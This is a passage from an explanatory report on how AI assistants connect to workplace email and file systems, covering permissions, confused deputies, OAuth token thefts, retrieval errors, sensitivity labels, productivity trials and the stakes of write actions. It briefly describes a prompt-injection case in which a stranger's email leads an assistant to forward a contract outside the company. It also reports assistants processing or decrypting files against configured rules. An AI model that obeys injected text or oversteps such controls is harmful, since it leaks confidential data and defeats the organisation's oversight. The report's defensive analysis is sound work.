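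The formula changes when the connector doesn't act as the user. With application permissions, U no longer applies, so access is S ∩ W and the assistant can reach the payroll spreadsheet. With a shared login, that login's rights replace the clerk's.

### What "inherits your permissions" leaves out

Anthropic tells customers that Claude "inherits each person's permissions from the connected service". This accurately describes access for connectors that act as the user, since no scope or workspace setting can give them access the user lacks. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) calls the connector's long permission list alarming at first glance, then gives Anthropic's answer that the permissions are all delegated.

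This is less reassuring the larger U is. The security blog ad-cloud-sec points out that a user's administrative roles count towards U. A connector signed in as an IT administrator may therefore reach far more than one signed in as the clerk, even if both have the same scopes.

Companies also grant permissions on the assumption that people will use few of them. The clerk may have access to an entire shared drive because working out which folders the job requires would take too long. The clerk opens only a small part of the drive, usually for a reason, and might hesitate before reading a colleague's appraisal. The company relied on that restraint and on the clerk's limited time instead of restricting access in the settings. Within seconds, an assistant can search everything the clerk is allowed to open, including files that colleagues have shared too widely. Chinthareddy similarly warns that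 because an assistant can chain tools together on its own, an overly broad scope can give it access that nobody anticipated.

Removing the excess permissions, which were arguably already a problem, would help and would also limit what dishonest employees can do. But the clerk's work changes from week to week, so any practical set of permissions will cover more than today's task needs. Reducing S is also not always possible. SharePoint search in Claude's connector requires permission to read every site the user can reach, and Anthropic doesn't support grants for selected sites because the underlying search covers the whole organisation.

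Conditions on a person's access don't always work the same way when the person uses a connector. Suppose the company allows sign-ins only from the office network. Requests from Claude's connector come from Anthropic's network addresses wherever the clerk is, so the rule blocks the connector for everyone unless an administrator exempts those addresses. A rule requiring a company-approved laptop only partly works. In Anthropic's tests, Microsoft checked the device used to connect the account, not the one in use at the time of the request, so the clerk could connect from an approved laptop and then use the assistant from an unapproved phone.

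### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described the "confused deputy", a program with legitimate authority that someone leads into using that authority for their own purpose. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Customers of a commercial computing service shared the compiler, which had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory that also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. That customer had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

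The same mistake can occur in a gateway in front of a company's connectors. Kumar and colleagues note that without the check on who may use a shared account, anyone who could reach a tool would gain all the privileges of the account behind it. They also worry that the nightly calendar program could act as an employee if a faulty configuration let it obtain a token in that employee's name. Their gateway prevents this by allowing only people to use the sign-in method that produces such tokens.

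Protecting the assistant itself is harder. Suppose a stranger's email contains text that leads the model to forward Harlow's contract to an outside address, an attack known as prompt injection. If the clerk may forward the contract, the scopes cover forwarding, and the workspace has enabled it, then the action is inside U ∩ S ∩ W. The three checks establish that the clerk's connector may forward the contract, but they don't test whether it is doing so for the clerk or for the stranger.

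Hardy proposed that each request carry the right to use the file it names. The compiler would then have tried to write the debugging output with the customer's authority, and failed. The equivalent for the clerk would be a token valid only for one email thread and one recipient. Gmail has no scope that narrow. Google's closest option is a set of scopes for add-ons (small programs that run inside Gmail), which allow access only while the user is working with the add-on.

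### Whose name is in the log

If someone forwards the contract, the company will want to know whether the clerk or the assistant did it. A connector that acts as the clerk leaves records in the clerk's name. Anthropic says that the customer's audit log records the time, user, operation and resource of calls from its Microsoft 365 connector, and that Anthropic keeps its own log of tool use. An investigator may need both logs to tell the clerk's actions from Claude's.

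Other people have even less information about who acted. As of late 2026, emails that Claude sends through Outlook include a header that identifies them as started by an agent, but most mail programs don't display such headers. Claude's calendar changes, file changes and Teams messages have no label, so a colleague who receives a Teams message in the clerk's name can't tell whether the clerk or Claude wrote it.

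One proposal is to give each agent its own identity. Its actions would then appear under its own name, and the company could disable it without locking out an employee. But an agent with its own account is no longer limited by an employee's permissions, so someone has to decide what it may access. If several people can give it instructions, it may also do things for one of them that the person's own permissions wouldn't allow. Claude's Microsoft 365 connector does not support this and works only through individual users.

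Token exchange, a standard published in 2020, records both identities. In Kumar and colleagues' gateway, the employee first signs in and the agent receives a token in the employee's name. The agent presents this to the company's sign-in service, which issues a new token for use at the gateway. Its essential content looks like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "accounts-clerk",
  "act": { "sub": "email-assistant" }
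}
```

In the token, the outer `sub` (subject) field identifies the person and the `act` (actor) field identifies the agent. If the agent passes the job to a second agent, a further token exchange adds another level. The sign-in service signs the token, so an agent can't remove its own name without making the token invalid.

Kumar and colleagues report that they were once asked in a security review what every agent had done for every user in the past month, and that they could answer with a single query of the gateway's log. They describe one company's experience and give no measurements, but the benefit is easy to believe, since each server had previously kept its own kind of log, or none. Where the gateway uses a shared account, however, the source system can still identify only that account, not the individual user.

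Even a record with both names doesn't show what the clerk wanted. The token would look the same whether the clerk asked for the contract to be sent or the assistant forwarded it unprompted. To tell these cases apart, the company would have to keep the clerk's request and any approval along with the record of the call.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of many companies. Customers had granted the tokens to Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams made by the software company Salesloft. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to customers' other programs.

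Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that attackers stole data from Salesforce from August 8 to at least August 18. The tokens gave them access to records of customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. One query requested up to 10,000 cases. The attackers searched the copied data for more credentials, including passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and access tokens for the data warehouse Snowflake. On August 9 they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

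Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop. When The Hacker News reported on the breach in September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. Google's count may include organisations that lost nothing, and some affected companies may not have come forward.

Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens as genuine, so the attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce or a customer's password. They could do whatever each customer had allowed Drift's connection to do. Logs that record only the connection can't show whether a query came from Drift or the attackers. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to look for unusual activity by the Drift connection user, and supplied network addresses and software names that could help tell the two apart.

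Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20. This ended the access to Salesforce, but each customer still had to find and replace the passwords and keys already copied from its records. Drift's language model apparently played no part in the theft, so the case is evidence about the danger of one company storing tokens for hundreds of others, which applies to any connector whose operator keeps tokens on its servers.

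SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the Drift theft to the criminal group ShinyHunters, along with similar later thefts through Gainsight and Klue, two other business programs that connect to Salesforce. Poireault (2026) reports in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed the Klue breach had affected them.

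A smaller case in 2026 is closer to everyday use of AI assistants. Context.ai offered an office suite whose agents could act in users' other programs. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder entered its cloud environment in March, probably took some users' OAuth tokens, and appears to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of the web-hosting company Vercel. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) reported that the attacker took over that employee's Workspace account, then their Vercel account, and read a limited number of customers' configuration values, which can include passwords and keys. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee grant this access on their own.

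## How assistants read inboxes and file stores

A token lets a connector read a mailbox or file store, but the assistant still has to find the few relevant pages among thousands. Two designs are common. In a live query, the connector runs the source system's own search when the user asks a question. With a synced index, the assistant's maker copies the documents in advance and searches the copies. The choice affects how current the answers are and how long people can keep reading files after they lose permission to open them.

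### Live queries and synced indexes

The clerk's search for the Harlow invoice was a live query: the mailbox server applied the clerk's access rights at that moment, and the connector then fetched the message that the model had chosen. A synced index does much of the work before anyone asks a question:

1. The connector copies files, or the text in them, to the maker's servers, along with a record of who may open each one.
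2. Software on those servers splits the text into passages. It typically computes an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers representing its meaning.
3. The connector returns at intervals to collect changes.
4. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and leaves out any that the stored permissions don't allow the user to see.
5. The host adds the remaining passages to the context window, and the model writes an answer.

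| | Live query | Synced index |
|---|---|---|
| New and edited files | Available once the source system's search lists them | Available after the next sync |
| Coverage | Whatever the source system's search can find and the connector can open | Whatever the maker has copied |
| Speed | Each question takes one or more requests to the source system | Usually faster, because the copies are ready to search |
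| Withdrawn access | The source system refuses the next request | The old permissions apply until the next sync |

Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* calls the delay in the last row a "stale permissions window". If a synced index updates at 2 a.m. each day and the company removes the clerk from the payroll folder at 9 a.m., the assistant can quote payroll files to the clerk for another 17 hours. If the index syncs every T hours, the window lasts at most T hours and T/2 on average, plus the time the sync takes. It can last longer if some syncs collect new text but not new permissions. The maker can avoid the delay by checking permissions for each match with the source system before using it, though this makes the search slower.

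Live queries can also miss content. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* lists six supported file types and a limit of 100 MiB per file. Larger files don't appear in the results, so the user may not realise the search skipped them. Other files appear in the results, but ChatGPT can't extract their text.

OpenAI has offered both live and synced connectors. In June 2025 it introduced live connectors for SharePoint, Dropbox and Box and a synced one for Google Drive, the technology site Thurrott reported. An administrator could set up the Google Drive sync for a whole company, but people who joined the ChatGPT workspace later did not get access automatically. That October, *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) criticized a synced SharePoint connector, warning that companies risked losing control of information once the connector had copied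 their sites to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI lacked the compliance features Microsoft had built for SharePoint.

According to OpenAI's December 2026 documentation, sync is "no longer available", whether an administrator or an individual authorised it. Members now connect Google Drive for live access. Other products still use synced indexes. Glean, which sells a workplace search engine and assistant, indexes its customers' documents. Google's Gemini Enterprise had sync connectors when Microsoft tested it in May 2026.

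### How an outdated draft can become the answer

Both designs have to rank what they find, because only a small part of a mailbox or file store fits in the context window. A keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query, usually giving more weight to rare words. An embedding search compares meanings. If q is the embedding of the question and d the embedding of a passage, a common measure is

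similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The software passes on the passages with the highest scores, perhaps the top three or the top ten.

Imagine that the clerk asks, "How long do we have to pay Harlow?" The scores below are invented, but the pattern is realistic:

| Passage | Similarity | Does it give the current terms? |
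|---|---|---|
| Draft contract, March: "The customer shall pay Harlow within 60 days." | 0.86 | No, the parties changed them |
| Harlow's price list: "For payment terms, see your contract." | 0.71 | No |
| Company policy: "We normally pay suppliers within 45 days." | 0.69 | No |
| Finance director's email to Harlow, June: "Fine, let's go with 30." | 0.31 | Yes |

If the software gives the model the top three results, the model will probably answer "60 days" and cite the contract. That answer is fluent and matches its source, but it's wrong. Similarity scores measure how closely a passage resembles the question, so a draft can score as high as the signed version. The email that settled the matter scores low because it makes sense only as a reply to an earlier message. A keyword search would miss it too, because it contains neither "pay" nor "Harlow".

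To reduce the risk of relying on outdated information, the connector can fetch whole email threads instead of single messages, and the software can favour recent documents. An agent can also search again, for example for a signed contract after finding a draft, but it has to recognise that the draft may be out of date. A link to the source lets the user confirm that the passage exists, but doesn't show whether a later document replaced the source.

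Some of these problems appeared in trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot by British government departments. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, reports that some users complained in interviews about searches for specific emails and documents. One said Copilot returned "random things" because they contained a single word from the request. In the Department for Business and Trade's evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 22% of 300 respondents recalled Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, while 43% recalled none. Most of the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

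Those figures cover every kind of task, including web questions, and include only the errors people noticed. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions trusted Copilot most with internal material because they knew it well enough to check the answers, but a clerk who has to ask for Harlow's payment terms can't check the answer from memory.

### Files that were open but hard to find

Permission filtering keeps out files that the user isn't allowed to open. It doesn't help with oversharing, where a file's permissions let in more people than its owner intended. A manager might save a salary review in a folder that the whole company can open, or create a company-wide link because it's quicker than naming six people. The file may go unnoticed for years because nobody else knows its name or location. But when a clerk asks an assistant how the company decides pay rises, the assistant retrieves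 the salary review because it's the best match and the clerk has permission to open it.

Confidential information can also leak through someone who is allowed to read it, and correcting file permissions doesn't prevent this because they are already correct. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Stopping Copilot Access to SharePoint Online Sites and Document Libraries* (2024) warned that Copilot could use material from a confidential site in its responses to anyone with access to that site. Users are supposed to check the text before sharing it, but may miss a confidential figure when they are in a hurry.

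Microsoft advises organisations to check for overshared content and for inactive or ownerless sites before they start using Copilot, and to repeat the assessment every 30 days. It also sells a stopgap called Restricted Content Discovery, which leaves a site's permissions unchanged but hides its files from the searches of people who haven't used them recently. In Microsoft's tests in May 2026, Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could find a file on a restricted site only if the user had recent contact with it. Anyone with the link can still open a hidden file.

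File names and other metadata can reveal information even when a user can't read the file. A name such as "Redundancies, January 2027" would be enough to start a rumour. Microsoft also tested assistants on a file in a site restricted to certain groups, using an account outside those groups. Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini did not summarise the file, but Claude's reply confirmed that it existed and gave a high-level summary based on search metadata.

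### Sensitivity labels and data-loss rules

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to a file or email. Some labels only mark the item, while others also encrypt it and limit what each reader may do. For example, a reader needs a right called EXTRACT to copy content out of an encrypted item. Administrators can also set separate data-loss prevention rules, for example to stop Copilot from processing anything with a certain label.

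Encryption is the stronger barrier because the reader's software needs permission to decrypt the file. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Stop Microsoft 365 Users Uploading SharePoint Online and OneDrive* (2025), encryption effectively stopped ChatGPT from reading a file's contents, and Copilot Chat faced much the same barrier if the user lacked the EXTRACT right. But labels don't cover metadata, so labelled files can still turn up in Copilot searches, as Tony Redmond pointed out in *Why Copilot Access to "Restricted" Passwords Isn't as Big an Issue* (2025). He recommended Restricted Content Discovery or a data-loss rule instead.

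Microsoft compared how four assistants treat labelled files on May 18, 2026. It sells one of the four and published the results in a paper that recommends it over the others. For each case, the testers gave every assistant a link to a SharePoint file and asked for a summary:

| Condition of the file | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, with a rule against Copilot processing it | Blocked | Read it | Read it | Read it |
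| Encrypted by its label; the user may open it | Read it | Did not decrypt it | Did not decrypt it | Did not decrypt it |
| Encrypted, with a rule against Copilot processing it | Blocked | Did not decrypt it | Did not decrypt it | Decrypted a "content preview" |
| Encrypted, with extraction restricted, and open in Excel | Blocked | Summarised it | Not applicable | Summarised it |

The first row is less damaging to the competitors than it looks, because the test used a rule that blocks Copilot. It showed that other companies' assistants don't follow instructions written for Microsoft's. The result is still a useful warning, since a company that bars Copilot from its confidential files probably wants to bar the other assistants too, and may assume it has.

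Encryption mostly stopped the assistants from reading files. The exception was Claude, which decrypted a preview, but only when there was also a rule against processing. Such a rule should not make a file easier to read, so the two tests may have differed in some other way. The Excel results involve add-ins that work inside the open program, not connectors. Excel had already decrypted the file for the user, which may be why the add-ins could read it.

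Vendors have added their own controls. By December 2026, companies could exclude SharePoint files and Outlook messages with chosen labels from ChatGPT. The Outlook setting doesn't separately check attachments for labels, so it could miss a confidential contract attached to an unlabelled message. Glean can leave files with chosen labels out of its index, but customers have to ask Glean's staff to switch this on.

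Microsoft's comparison left out email, where Copilot itself had failed to follow labels a few months earlier. Microsoft identified the fault on January 21, 2026, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, reported that this happened even where customers had data-loss rules. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February.

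A Microsoft spokesperson said in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, though some headlines made it sound like a leak to strangers. This fits Microsoft's description of the fault, which involved emails that the users had written themselves. But customers had set Copilot not to process these emails, and it did so for at least two weeks. A user could have asked for a summary of the week's work and passed on a confidential detail without noticing where it came from.

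### Where the retrieved text goes

When an assistant reads an email through a connector, the text passes from the mailbox to the systems of the assistant's maker. Microsoft argues that Copilot has an advantage because it can process files within the customer's Microsoft 365 environment. With other assistants, the customer's rules on retention and auditing may no longer cover the retrieved text.

OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes several places where that text can end up. ChatGPT may save relevant details in Memory, its store of information for later chats, unless the app or source prevents this. It may also use those details in web searches, so if the clerk asks whether Harlow is in financial trouble, the search query could include a detail from a private email. Apps the user has enabled may also receive relevant details from the user's chats, including details that came from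 a different app.

Text that becomes part of a chat is kept according to the chat's retention settings, which in a business workspace depend on the company's policy. Enterprise and education customers may also have compliance records containing the request to an app and information from its response. An exported copy of these records can outlast the chat. Customers can choose the region where ChatGPT stores certain content, but this doesn't guarantee that every processing step or outside app stays in that region.

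By default, OpenAI does not train models on information that Business, Enterprise and Edu customers access through apps, but it may do so for Free, Plus, Go and Pro users if "Improve the model for everyone" is on. An employee who connects a work mailbox to a personal ChatGPT account may therefore put the company's email under the terms for personal accounts. A company can prevent some of these connections, but only by setting up restrictions in advance. The Department for Business and Trade said that Microsoft's licensed Copilot product does not train on the data users enter.

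### What reading by assistant does to working time

The largest randomised trial of an assistant with access to work email found that the assistant reduced the time people spent on email. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm recruited volunteers or other staff, and a random subset received Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months. In Outlook, Copilot could summarise threads, answer questions about them, flag messages that needed a reply and draft emails.

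Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, or 11%. Many workers rarely used it, so the researchers also estimated the effect on people whom a licence turned into regular users, meaning that they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. In simplified form, the calculation is

effect on regular users = effect of a licence ÷ increase in the share of regular users.

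The published figures imply that a licence raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. Dividing the 1.29 hours saved a week by 0.36 gives a saving of roughly 3.6 hours per regular user, or 31%. This calculation attributes the whole saving to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time. The 1.29-hour figure doesn't depend on that assumption and is a better guide to what a company might gain by handing out licences. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a saving of about two hours from what appears to be the same experiment.

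Workers with Copilot replied to about as many email threads as before, so they don't seem to have saved time by leaving email unanswered. They spent less time on email outside working hours. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), described their replies as somewhat faster, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main paper. Time in meetings did not change, nor did the time taken to finish single-author documents. Workers with a licence finished co-written documents about 42 hours sooner, from an average of 288 hours.

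Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, whose marketing team recruited the firms. Random assignment and activity logs make the result more credible than a satisfaction survey. But the logs record how long people had emails open in Outlook, so reading time would appear to fall if someone read a summary in Copilot's separate chat program instead. The researchers couldn't see what any message said, so they couldn't tell whether a summary had left out something important. The trial also can't separate the benefit of Copilot's help with reading from that of its help with drafting.

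British government trials rely mostly on staff's own reports of their time. The Department for Business and Trade asked staff to keep a diary for a week, and counted time spent on unused output, or on tasks they did only because they had Copilot, as time lost. After this adjustment, Copilot saved an average of 0.7 hours per task on searching for existing information, and 0.2 hours each on summarising and writing emails. The department found no robust evidence of higher productivity, but it had collected little data on this.

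The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 other staff. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, which is the average of its estimates for eight routine tasks. The largest savings were in searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes). The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe and suggests that the survey answers are rough. The result also depends on how the department adjusted for differences between the groups, since staff had volunteered for licences or been nominated by colleagues. The estimate rose from 11 minutes to 19 after the department adjusted for interest in AI.

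The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* involved 20,000 civil servants in late 2024. Users reported saving 26 minutes a day, or 130 minutes over a five-day week, but there was no comparison group. HMRC, the British tax authority, later ran a trial in which it allocated 3,000 licences at random. Participants reported saving 2% to 3% of their working week, about 60 minutes, according to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. HMRC had reduced its estimate to allow for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey. Its figure is not directly comparable with the 77 minutes that Dillon and colleagues measured, because theirs covers only email and HMRC's covers all kinds of work. Both are well below the 130 minutes reported in the Government Digital Service trial.

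## What assistants can change, and how much is at stake

A wrong answer about Harlow's payment terms does no damage until somebody acts on it. An assistant with write tools can act on it directly, by telling Harlow to expect payment in 60 days or by changing the due date in the accounts. The damage depends on the action, and ranges from a bad draft that someone can delete in a second to a payment to the wrong company that may never be recovered.

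### Three questions about a write action

MCP's "destructive" label is a poor guide to the stakes, since a tool's author can defend leaving it off `send_message`. Three questions work better. Can someone undo the action? Does it reach people outside the organisation? What does it set in motion? These are the usual answers for seven common actions:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Does it reach outsiders? | What can it set in motion? |
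|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft | Yes, by deleting it | No | Nothing, unless someone sends it |
| Sending an email | No, the sender can only send a correction | Yes, if any recipient is an outsider | Whatever the recipients do in response |
| Moving a meeting | Mostly | Yes, if the guests include outsiders | Notices to all the guests, new travel plans |
| Sharing a file | Only for people who haven't copied it | Yes, if the link works for outsiders | Downloads and further sharing |
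| Merging a code change | The code, usually; its effects, not always | Yes, if customers use the program | Automatic tests and release of the new version |
| Updating a customer record | Usually, if the program keeps the old value | Not directly | Automatic emails, invoices and tasks for staff |
| Making a payment | Only if the bank or the recipient cooperates | Yes, if the payee is an outsider | Delivery of goods, entries in the accounts |

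Restoring a record doesn't always undo the effects of an action. Suppose the assistant shares Harlow's contract through a link that anyone can open, and the clerk removes the link twenty minutes later. Anyone who downloaded the contract in the meantime still has it. The clerk can also move a meeting back to its old time, but the calendar program may already have notified ten people, and one of them may have cancelled a train ticket.

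Some changes can be undone only for a limited time. If an assistant deletes a contract from a file store that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and nobody looks for it for six weeks, the contract is gone. A reversible change that nobody notices can therefore do more harm than a conspicuous one.

Actions that reach outsiders are harder to contain. A company can tell its own staff to ignore a message, and its administrators can delete it from their mailboxes, but it can only ask an outside recipient such as Harlow to ignore or delete it.

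An action's further effects are the hardest of the three to judge, because they depend on the settings of other programs and the habits of the people who use them. The connector's maker can't know, and the clerk may not know, that a particular company's customer database sends an email whenever someone changes a certain field.

The stakes vary between calls to the same tool. A tool that updates supplier records can correct the spelling of a contact's name or change the bank account the company pays. The stakes also depend on how many records the assistant changes. Staff can correct one customer record by hand, but if an assistant changes 4,000 records and staff then edit some of them, restoring the old values would also erase those edits. A single rule for each tool will therefore be too strict for some calls and too lax for others.

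### How an action takes effect in an institution

Harlow's staff will assume that the clerk wrote any email sent from the clerk's account. They might record that invoice 2093 will be paid on Friday, stop sending reminders and release a delivery they had held back. If the clerk's company had already paid the invoice on November 25, a colleague copied on the email might pay it again to keep the promise.

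The effect of a message also depends on the sender's position. "Please pay Harlow today" might lead to questions if it comes from an intern's account and to a payment if it comes from the finance director's. The director may not have permission to make payments in the banking program, but someone else will make them when asked. The overlap of user rights, scopes and workspace settings describes what an account can do in software, but not what other people will do because the account asked them to.

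Software can act on a change to a record without anyone questioning the change first. Suppose an assistant misreads an email and changes a customer's status from "active" to "cancelled". The company has set up its customer database so that this change stops the next invoice, closes the customer's open support requests and sends a farewell email. A salesperson who notices the error can set the status back to "active", but that won't recall the email, and it won't reopen the support requests unless someone has written a rule for it. It may also start the sequence for new customers and send a welcome message.

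Code changes can have the widest effects. Programmers usually work on a copy of a program and then merge their change into the main version. In many companies, a merge starts an automatic process that tests the new version and, if it passes, installs it for customers. At these companies, an assistant with permission to merge can change a live service without using any tool called "deploy". Reversing the merge brings back the old code, but if the new version deleted customer data, someone has to restore that data from a backup.

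Many companies are willing to let AI agents make changes without a human reviewer. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports an August 2026 survey by the technology site VentureBeat of organisations that use autonomous agents. In the survey, 56% of respondents said they already let some changes go live after automated checks alone, or were building systems that would allow this within a year. In July, the share was 75%. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect a change in who answered, and the figures combine current practice with plans.

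### When a message binds the organisation

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person's review. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. A company therefore can't get out of an order just because its assistant placed it and nobody read the terms. The other rules of contract law still apply, including the need for an offer and an acceptance.

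Common-law rules on apparent authority can also bind a company to a promise that its employee had no permission to make. They apply if the company's own conduct gave the other side good reason to think the employee had it. Harlow could argue that a promise to pay an invoice, sent from the address of a clerk whose job is to handle invoices, meets this test. It would struggle to argue the same about an offer from that address to sell the company's headquarters.

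A false statement can cost an organisation money even without a contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but an email that an assistant sends from an employee's account would probably be even easier to attribute to the company.

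### How many tools can act

The largest count of what agents' tools can do comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its paper *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or plan, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 81% of the tools they checked.

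Stein then estimated how much people used the tools from the number of times they downloaded the servers:

| Group | Share of published tools | Share of estimated usage over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Developers had published more tools for reading than for acting, but the most downloaded servers had many action tools. Action tools rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, gives the first starting figure as 24% rather than 27%, but the trend is similar.

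Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools, which operate a web browser or a whole computer instead of one program. Servers with such tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of their downloads included the ability to act. Most perception tools had a narrow use, such as fetching data from one service.

Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and a download doesn't show that an agent ever called a tool. Stein also counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has 15 tools that click, type or upload and 5 that read pages, one installation adds 15 uses to the action group and 5 to perception, even if the agent only ever reads web pages. The rise to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install software that can act, but weaker evidence of how often that software acts.

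The data also leave out most of the connectors that office workers use, because someone who adds a ready-made connector to Claude downloads nothing from the registries that Stein tracked. Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, which fits a population made up mainly of developers. Stein argues that what developers use is nonetheless an early sign of what other users will get. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered a calendar connection in Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT.

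To estimate the stakes, Stein matched action tools to occupations and used a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most of the tools belonged to medium-stakes occupations, such as managing computer systems. Finance was the main exception, with more tools than expected for a high-stakes field. But the ratings describe whole occupations, and many tools in high-stakes occupations do the less serious parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

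The number of servers that can make payments grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, which suggests that payment tools spread about as fast as other tools. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents through the company's public API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their software. Claude classified each call from its context. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, made 80% of the calls.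 A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%.

These results are reassuring, but the last two figures are probably too high. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. On the other hand, a customer may review an agent's work in a separate program that Anthropic can't see. Some calls may also have been simulations, so some emails in the sample may never have reached anyone.

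Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most demanding. Checking every step of a long task is less practical, and experienced users of Claude's coding tool more often let it run and interrupt it when needed. The 73% average covers all calls, so it doesn't show how often humans were involved in the 0.8% that were irreversible. All, some or none of those could have been among the 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement.

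Anthropic's 0.8% may seem hard to square with Stein's 65%, but the two studies measured different things:

| | Stein | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Tools on servers that people downloaded | Calls that agents made |
| What the percentage covers | Tools that can change something or operate a computer | Calls whose effects appeared irreversible |
| Where the data came from | Public servers, mainly for developers | Businesses using Claude through the API |
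| Result | 65% in February 2026 | 0.8% in late 2025 and early 2026 |

A coding agent might edit a file 60 times, run tests 40 times and then email the result to a customer. Stein would class the editing and testing tools as action tools, since that group includes running code, but only the email is irreversible. A low share of irreversible calls is therefore to be expected from agents that mostly write software, and software work accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample. Agents that handle correspondence may have a much higher share. In the Harlow example, one call in four was irreversible.

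Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company whose agents make 50,000 calls a day would make 400 irreversible calls every day. The share of tasks that involved an irreversible call may differ from 0.8%, because long coding tasks contribute many more calls to the sample than short office tasks do.

Claude's separate risk scores are less convincing. On a scale from 1 to 10, it gave an average score of 2.2 to a group of calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit without supervision, and 4.4 to a group that retrieved medical records for users. Cryptocurrency trades usually cannot be reversed. The low score may be reasonable if the sums were small or the trades were simulated, but neither Claude nor the researchers could determine that from the calls alone.

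In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that 7% of work conversations in its chat and Cowork products mainly produced a draft email. People gave much less direction in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The median conversation that produced an article took a single human prompt there, compared with 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork. If office work moves to products that operate more like Claude Code, human involvement may fall even when the task stays the same. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies measure how well people oversee AI agents' actions on the companies' own systems.

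### The case for limiting actions instead of knowledge

One response to these risks is to restrict what a model knows or to train it to refuse harmful requests. Another is to leave the model as it is and restrict its tools. For any one harmful action,

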